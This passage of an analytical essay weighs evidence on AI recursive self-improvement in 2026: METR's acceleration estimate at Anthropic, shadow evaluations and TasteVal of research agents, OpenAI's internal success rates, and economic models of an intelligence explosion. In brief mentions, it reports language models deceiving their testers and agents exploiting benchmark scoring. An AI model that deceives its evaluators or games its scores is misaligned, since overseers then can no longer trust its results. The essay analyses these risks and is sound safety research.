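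That number is rough, since the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

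For a loop to exist, AI has to help make better AI, and the better AI has to help more than the last one did. METR's estimate is evidence that AI is helping, and the rise in work led by Claude is evidence that newer models help more. Neither is conclusive, but together they make a much stronger case than Madden and McDermott's own. Both also cover July 2026, so the authors were probably right when they wrote that a slow form of recursive self-improvement had begun.

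### Two meanings of the same term

Anthropic could still be right, because Favaro and Clark meant full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, while Madden and McDermott were describing a partial form, in which AI does much of the work and people approve the steps. Favaro and Clark don't deny in their essay that the partial form exists. They write in the introduction that AI is "already accelerating the development of AI systems", and they sometimes add the word "full" when they discuss AI that builds its own successors.

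Madden and McDermott partly caused the confusion themselves. Near the start of the article they define recursive self-improvement as the point "when AI systems can improve themselves by themselves", which is more or less Anthropic's definition. By that definition "we are not there yet" is true, and it would stay true however much code AI wrote under human supervision. A few paragraphs later they write of "this form of recursive self-improvement", which people have to approve, without telling readers that they are now using a wider definition.

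Axios has also used the term loosely. In May it applied the term to any way AI helps speed up AI research, after Anthropic's new research agenda reported "early signs" of this. By August, in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), full recursive self-improvement required AI to help build a series of increasingly powerful successors with minimal human guidance, which the industry had yet to achieve.

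| What counts as recursive self-improvement | Who uses this meaning | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to speed up AI research | Axios in May | Very probably |
| AI does much of the work and people approve the steps | Madden and McDermott, later in the article | Yes, at Anthropic |
| AI repeatedly helps build its successors with minimal human guidance | Axios in August, for the "full" form | No |
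| AI designs and builds its successor entirely by itself | Anthropic | No |

People who agree on the facts can therefore give opposite answers. According to 吕, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said in September that an agent running the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of getting a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to run on Chinese-made chips, which took two weeks. Tang thought that full recursive self-improvement was still far off but that a loop in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model was already running. That is very close to the Galway position. (Getting a model to run on new chips doesn't make it more capable, however, so this is a fairly modest sort of loop.)

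Yang, an expert quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), looked at similar facts and concluded that this wasn't yet genuine recursive self-improvement. Yang thinks a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself, whereas today people decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Der Spiegel also reports that developers have to check AI's code line by line because the AI too often invents things that don't work. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which people can't keep up with reviewing the code and Claude reads all of it. But Yang is right that people still choose the goals, and Madden and McDermott don't claim otherwise.

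A small disagreement remains once the definitions are clear. Favaro and Clark write that we are "likely heading into" a future in which AI does most of the work under human direction, while Madden and McDermott think something like it is already here. They differ on how much automation is enough, and Epoch AI's scale is more useful for discussing that than a yes or no. The article would have been clearer if Madden and McDermott had said from the start that they meant the partial form.

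### Chips that help to design chips

A wide definition of partial recursive self-improvement may cover too much. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on existing chips. Faster chips let the software try more layouts, which helps the engineers design chips that are faster still. People approve every step, and a cycle takes years. If partial recursive self-improvement only means that a technology helps people make a better version of it, the chip industry has been doing it for decades, and Madden and McDermott have only pointed out a way in which AI is like other technologies.

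Chan and colleagues raise this comparison and reply that AI may differ in how much it contributes to the next generation. By Amdahl's law, doubling a tool's speed saves 2.5% of the total time if the tool does 5% of the work on its successor, but 40% if it does 80%. As AI takes over more of the tasks people used to do, each advance speeds up more of the work on the next one.

This is a good reply, but the share of the work can't be the whole answer. Engineers used to draw chip layouts by hand, and software now does nearly all of it. The engineers moved on to other parts of the job, and no explosion followed. Something similar could happen in AI research if people keep finding valuable work that AI can't do. The better reason to expect a different result is that a layout program only lays out chips, so somebody has to write another program to automate the next task. A language model that gets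 better at programming often also gets better at running experiments and reading results, so an improvement can spread to tasks that nobody was specifically trying to automate. Whether it will spread to all of them is much less certain.

The reply also means the answer depends on the date. In early 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code and was a useful tool, much as chip-design software is. By August 2026 it was leading a quarter of the research and engineering. No percentage marks the beginning of recursive self-improvement, but the comparison with chips fit Claude's role in early 2025 much better than its role in August 2026. The two loops have also started to merge. 吕 reports that Google will use a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve, its AI agent for designing algorithms, in the next generation of its TPU chips, which run AI models.

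### Questions the article doesn't answer

The editors at News Arena India asked in their headline whether recursive self-improvement would "spark AI superintelligence". Madden and McDermott don't answer that question. They say self-improvement could "potentially" lead to superintelligence and report Yudkowsky's fear of human extinction, but they give no date or probability for superintelligence or full recursive self-improvement. Showing that a partial form exists wouldn't settle the question because, as with Good's argument, each improvement might be smaller than the last and the total gain might be small.

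Madden and McDermott also don't explain how the slow form would turn into a fast one. The process they say has begun takes months or years per cycle and needs people's approval. But they argue for inspections of AI companies on the grounds that a model that is "quickly recursively self-improving" could be out of human control before its release. They do have a separate reason to worry about the slow form, which is that language models have already deceived the people testing them. But the article doesn't argue that the slow form is likely to speed up or to continue without people's approval, and either argument would make the case for inspections much stronger.

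## The view that AI agents cannot yet do AI research

Even if a slow form of self-improvement has begun, it will need people as long as AI can't do the research itself. Sceptics think AI can't do that yet. They mostly accept that agents can write code and raise a score that someone else has defined. But research also takes judgement, and Anthropic's code figures show little about that. Madden and McDermott's observation that language models can work on the code they come from doesn't show much about it either.

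In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, written for Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) reports the views of Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang thinks AI still needs people to set its goals and is not good enough at judging its own results. He calls the second problem, verification, "the real gap". If a system can't tell whether its new version is better than the old one, it may keep a worse version and build on that, or self-improvement may stop after one round.

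Salvaggio adds that a benchmark can contain only problems that fit on a test, so high scores are weak evidence that agents can do the rest of research. Salvaggio also expects groups of agents to converge on similar work because they are copies of one model, and compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Agents did converge in Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, but giving them different starting points was an easy remedy.

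### Two unpublished papers

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions that have no score to improve (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Other groups had submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but conference review is a poor measure of quality. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer could also submit dozens of papers and announce only the ones accepted.

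Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote it grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders know the question very well.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model's predictions from them might no longer be reliable.

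Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had its own computer, access to the web, rented chips for experiments and $3,000 of credit to pay for the model. It also had six days, including a one-day extension. It could pass tasks to other agents and get its drafts reviewed by several AI systems. The original authors gave these scores:

| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
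| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

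The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, the software running them. Before the experiment, nine out of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own early approaches. Salvaggio writes that, beyond the engineering, the models "failed spectacularly". That fairly describes the finished papers but not the agents' first ideas.

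### What went wrong

The agents dropped good ideas on very little evidence. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, after experiments that relied heavily on artificial changes to the data. It then argued that nobody could build the detector. Because the agents began with their most ambitious ideas, rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

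Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures:

1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires.
2. They didn't find creative ways round the flaws in their experiments.
3. They didn't abandon a failing approach and start again.
4. They managed their time and money badly.
5. They gradually stopped following their instructions.

The first three are hard to tell apart, and the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had just become locked into an early conclusion. The other two are more mundane. Both agents spent less than half of their credit, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

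The agents' response to criticism matters most for Yang's argument. Each agent could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. Apparently, an AI system could recognise that the work was poor, but the agents didn't know how to fix it. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research, and this weakness might not last long. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

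Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the results didn't support them. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, people had to catch agents exploiting the scoring. A fixed score makes it easier to see whether an agent has succeeded, but the agent can also exploit it.

### How much weight two papers can bear

To check whether the failures were specific to one model or to OpenClaw, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables of data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found a real dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

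Two papers is a very small sample. An agent that could answer half of all such questions well would fail on both papers a quarter of the time. However, the records of the agents' six days of work are more informative than the two grades, and they show much the same mistakes in each run. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. That might have lowered the grades by a point, but it's unlikely to explain scores this low for papers that AI reviewers were rejecting too. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the records.

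A more serious limit is that the study compares six days of an agent's work with papers that took people months. A good doctoral student with six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use all the time and money they had, and that the graders complained about the choice of experiments rather than how many the agents ran. This is a good reason to think more time wouldn't have got these agents' papers accepted, but it doesn't show how far behind people the agents were.

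Models have also improved since the evaluation. Anthropic had deliberately limited what its stronger Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it properly. They plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

In October, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in *TasteVal*. They divide research judgement, which they call "research taste", into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test covers the last two. Each model or person describes an experiment in words, and the same separate agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, so coding skill should make little difference.

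The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, about three per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

They then calculate how much sooner one attempt reaches a result than another:

compute multiplier = hours the expert used / hours the model needed for the same score

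If the expert's best score took the full 40 hours and a model matched it in 20, the multiplier would be 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, which Jaffe and Sherburn measure without regard to how long the models took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The models' speed at matching an expert's result is improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

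Jaffe and Sherburn also ran TasteVal on Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers. It scored 0.84, close to the best experts. So a model can be nearly as good as an expert at designing experiments for a fixed problem and still write a paper that deserves a strong reject. TasteVal therefore doesn't refute the shadow evaluations, and the model's age can't fully explain the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Opus 5.5 scores 2.7 times as high as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, but we can't tell from this how much better it would do on an open question.

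One likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal normally shows the model a score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the score and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 on the normal versions to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's multiplier also fell by more than half. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, Yang's argument about verification would predict such a drop.

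A visible score also makes it easier to benefit from AI's low cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could buy about thirty of the model's attempts for the price of one expert's. The company can keep the best attempt if a program can score them, but most of the saving disappears if an expert needs several days to judge each one, as might happen with a research paper.

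The models had weaknesses even on these tasks. The best human experts began by measuring how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another recent Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly drew large conclusions from small experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system look for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, which weakens the result as evidence that AI doesn't invent anything. The better models and most of the experts did well by combining known methods, so original ideas may be less necessary for this kind of work than sceptics suggest.

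### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how well agents do on tasks that the company's own researchers give them. These tasks are closer to the daily work of building AI than either test. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

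A success rate below half can still be useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time and is no help otherwise, the researcher saves about 21 minutes per task on average. At 46%, the researcher saves about 63 minutes, so doubling the success rate roughly triples the time saved.

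The success rate depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they have learned to hand over the tasks that agents are good at, some of the improvement comes from that change rather than from better models.

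These results are much lower than tests like METR's would suggest. Early in the year, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time, yet in October OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of tasks that take four hours or less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that an extrapolation from METR's tests overestimated the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI by a factor of 33. This is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's suggestion that in 2027 AI could be doing tasks that take a person weeks, at least for ordinary research work.

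Naam also finds that the length of these tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. The 46% and 35% figures look less discouraging because by October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

### How much of AI research is open-ended

The three sources of evidence cover different parts of research:

| | Who chose the problem | Who or what judged the result | Did the agent see a score as it worked? |
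|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | The same authors | No, only reviews by AI systems |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designers of the test | A scoring program | Yes, except in four altered tasks |
| OpenAI | Its researchers, by and large | The company, by estimating whether agents finished unaided | It depends on the task |

Agents now do well when a program can score the result, and much worse when somebody has to judge whether it is interesting or sound. The sceptics and Anthropic could probably agree on that, but they differ on how much AI progress depends on work that needs such judgement. If Favaro and Clark are right that most progress is routine, agents could speed up most of AI research even if they still couldn't write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended,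 or whether faster AI progress would need the skills they tested.

OpenAI's interviews with its staff offer a little evidence. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, agents were contributing to some of the ideas behind new models by the autumn, although "helped" could mean anything from suggesting an idea to running the experiment that confirmed it.

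Other tests from 2026 still support the sceptics on judgement. Anthropic found that models were worse than experienced researchers at picking the better of two proposals for safety research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one task had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring, so this task is closer to the shadow evaluations than TasteVal is.

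These results are compatible with the slow form of self-improvement that Madden and McDermott describe, in which people can supply the judgement that agents lack. They count against the idea that the process would continue if AI companies removed people now. Yang's point about goals remains largely untested, because people chose the problems in the shadow evaluations and TasteVal, and OpenAI's figures are for work that its researchers handed over. Some researchers aren't counting on people keeping the role of choosing problems, including one at OpenAI who expressed "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

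## Whether the improvement cycle will stay slow

Madden and McDermott think a cycle of self-improvement takes months or years because people have to approve it and training takes a long time. They don't explain why either of these should stay true.

Progress can also speed up without the cycle getting shorter. A company that trains a new model every six months could double its pace by training one every three months, or by keeping the six-month cycle and fitting twice as many improvements into each model.

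### How AI could multiply the researchers

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could speed up the improvement cycle. Once AI systems can do research, a company can add researchers by running more copies. Those researchers find ways to make AI more capable or cheaper to run, which gives the company better researchers or more of them. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software improvements because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, but has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

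The possible size of this workforce explains why they take the loop seriously. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

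The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. A company that used all this capacity for research would also have none left for customers. And millions of copies of one model would be less useful than millions of people if the copies kept having the same ideas, as Anthropic's agents did when nobody gave them different starting points. But even 1% of the estimate would be 200,000 researchers.

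Chan and colleagues name four frictions that push the other way:

1. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers may duplicate each other's work.
2. Research needs compute for experiments and data for training.
3. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and progress then waits for people to do them.
4. Some processes, such as training runs, simply take a long time.

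The last of these is the long training period that Madden and McDermott describe. Human approval isn't on the list. It overlaps with the tasks that are hard to automate, but a company can drop an approval step whenever it likes, while it can't hand over work that AI is unable to do.

### Returns to research effort

Economists have a standard way to weigh extra researchers against harder problems. Let S be the level of a company's software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be the amount of research labour. The model assumes that S improves at the rate

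dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is lower, progress less than doubles. The exponent β measures how quickly the problems get harder. If β is 1, a team of fixed size makes the same absolute gain every year, so its percentage gain halves each time S doubles.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as a company can hire. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S. If we put S in place of E and divide by S, the growth rate of the software is proportional to

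S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is bigger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so the dividing line is at r = 1.

If β is 1 and the first doubling of S after full automation takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 months at r = 1.2, because each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. At r = 0.8, the second doubling takes about 13.8 months.

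| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In his paragraph, Good left open whether each improvement would be followed by an equally large one, and r is an attempt to measure this. The table also shows that improvement need not be sudden when r is above 1. If the first doubling took a year and r were 1.2, people would still have several years to notice what was happening.

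### Why the estimates of r are weak

Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and across the three subfields λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of how fast software has recently been making training more efficient. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

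The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of them excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, and that count depends on where one draws the subfield's boundaries.

A more basic problem is that computing power grew very quickly during the years these estimates cover. Some of the progress that looks like better software may have needed the extra chips. For example, the Transformer's advantage over older designs is much larger when developers train with a great deal of compute. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips would hardly grow, so the true r could be lower than these estimates.

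Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat having better AI researchers as if it were the same as having more of them, although one brilliant researcher may find something that many mediocre ones never would.

The λ of 1.40 also looks odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would give 2.6 times as much progress, even though researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.8 and its ratio to β stayed the same, progress would still become ten times as fast, but it would take about 28 months instead of 17.

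The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with the figures that Chan and colleagues use, the software becomes infinitely good about two months after the tenfold point. They acknowledge that models of this kind break down there, and that economists have tested them only on growth of a few percent a year. The estimates are therefore a decent reason to take an acceleration seriously, but a poor basis for predicting how long it would take. They also describe what happens after full automation, which no company had achieved by December 2026.

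### Whether chips would run short

A company might have enough spare chips to test 20 ideas a month at a tenth of the scale of its largest training run. If AI gives it a thousand times as many researchers, it will have far more ideas but can still test only 20 a month, though the extra researchers will help it choose better ones. If a test at a ten-thousandth of full scale is just as informative, the same chips can test 20,000 ideas a month, so testing can keep up with the increase in researchers.

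The dispute over compute is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This finding comes from work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, so Whitfill has supplied evidence for both sides. More efficient software wouldn't remove the problem. An experiment of a given size would need fewer chips, but the largest training runs could also grow without using more chips, so an experiment that has to be a tenth of their size would still use a tenth of the chips.

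Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow like this. A larger workforce might learn to predict more full-scale results from very small trials. But the AI researchers also run on chips, so a company with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between thinking of ideas and testing them.

It is also unclear whether data or the tasks that AI can't do will keep the cycle slow. AI research is well suited to learning from one's own attempts, because an agent can often change something and measure the result, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough leads to an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people still limit the pace at any given moment, and the theory implies only that this limit could keep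 moving. There are no data on which tasks will remain.

### When an acceleration sustains itself

An improvement cycle can get faster because AI speeds it up or because a company keeps adding people and chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the cycle would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding them. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and show that even full automation doesn't guarantee it.

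Their calculation uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another goes up by 1%. If a 1% gain in software efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable find software improvements 1.2% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. The total also includes the direct effect of existing software on the search for more, which is 1−β in the earlier notation. The acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. With β at 1, the direct effect is zero, so the total is 0.6 and growth fades unless the company adds people or chips. With β at 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. After full automation, the loop through AI has strength λ in the model that Chan and colleagues use, so the condition becomes λ > β, which is the same as r > 1.

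This makes it easier to see how an explosion could fail to happen. Problems might get harder faster than AI gets better. Or the loop might produce a spurt of growth, perhaps an impressive one, and then weaken, because AI that greatly speeds up coding does little for a team that is waiting for chips or for somebody to choose an experiment. AI could also get much better at the narrow work of optimising AI without becoming equally useful for anything else.

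Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate for the present using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, but that the gain has been about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about 4 times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive.

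So by this September 2026 estimate, the loop wasn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports have been too optimistic before. But it is an average over a period when the benefit was rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

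Anthropic let METR look directly for an acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They compared Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index to see how much faster scores had risen since October 2025 than between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
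| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

Chan and Huamani (2026) write in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they had in the previous two.

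The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The scores are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

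METR saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, which gave it an advantage over anyone working from public information. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't changed lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Brinsa says only that they made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

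METR sees two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

### Whether AI caused it

METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration is very uncertain, because other things changed as well. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share. Another researcher described one way AI could be helping. People used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and with AI they try many more.

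The rise may also come partly from a change in how models are trained. Developers started training models to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI found that these reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, before the change, and ends well after it. Its average pace could therefore be slower than the normal pace for reasoning models, which would make the period since October 2025 look like an acceleration even if that normal pace had not changed. The one-off jump has the opposite effect, because it makes the earlier period look faster. Epoch AI adds that several other curves fit each measure well, so reasoning models are a serious rival explanation for part of the rise, though it would be hard to tell from the scores alone how large that part is.

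METR had other reasons for giving AI most of the credit, but Anthropic removed them from the published report. Bot Mutiny reports that the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

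This is a reasonable defence, and perhaps even a safety argument, but it means the public has to take the 80% figure on trust. METR has given some reason to trust it by disclosing its own possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. This finding bears directly on the dispute over compute, but Anthropic removed the analysis supporting it. Also, a company that keeps buying chips might not notice a chip shortage that would stop a loop running on software alone. METR's finding is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's next year than about whether r is above 1.

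### The August risk report

Anthropic had addressed the same question three months before METR, in its August report on the risks of its models. It said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests were no longer registering further gains in ability.

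METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

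The number 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause has to be plausibly AI and not, say, more compute. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

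Her conclusion goes slightly beyond the published figures, because METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in those months, the average would be lower than the fastest rate, and the acceleration by the policy's measure would be less than 1.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

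In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, the February edition, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Madden and McDermott make much the same point, that self-improvement can begin while people are still involved.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

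Cotra explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Suppose that progress used to come half from better software and half from more computing power. If the total doubles from 1 unit to 2 while computing power still contributes 0.5, software must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, so it must advance three times as fast. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the Cobb-Douglas sense that Kwa used, tripling software progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labour, because progress grows with the square root of labour.

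Cotra's own range at this stage is a four- to ninefold gain. She raises it to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. That is between the 3.5-fold gain Kwa thinks would double progress and the fortyfold gain Anthropic gave in April.

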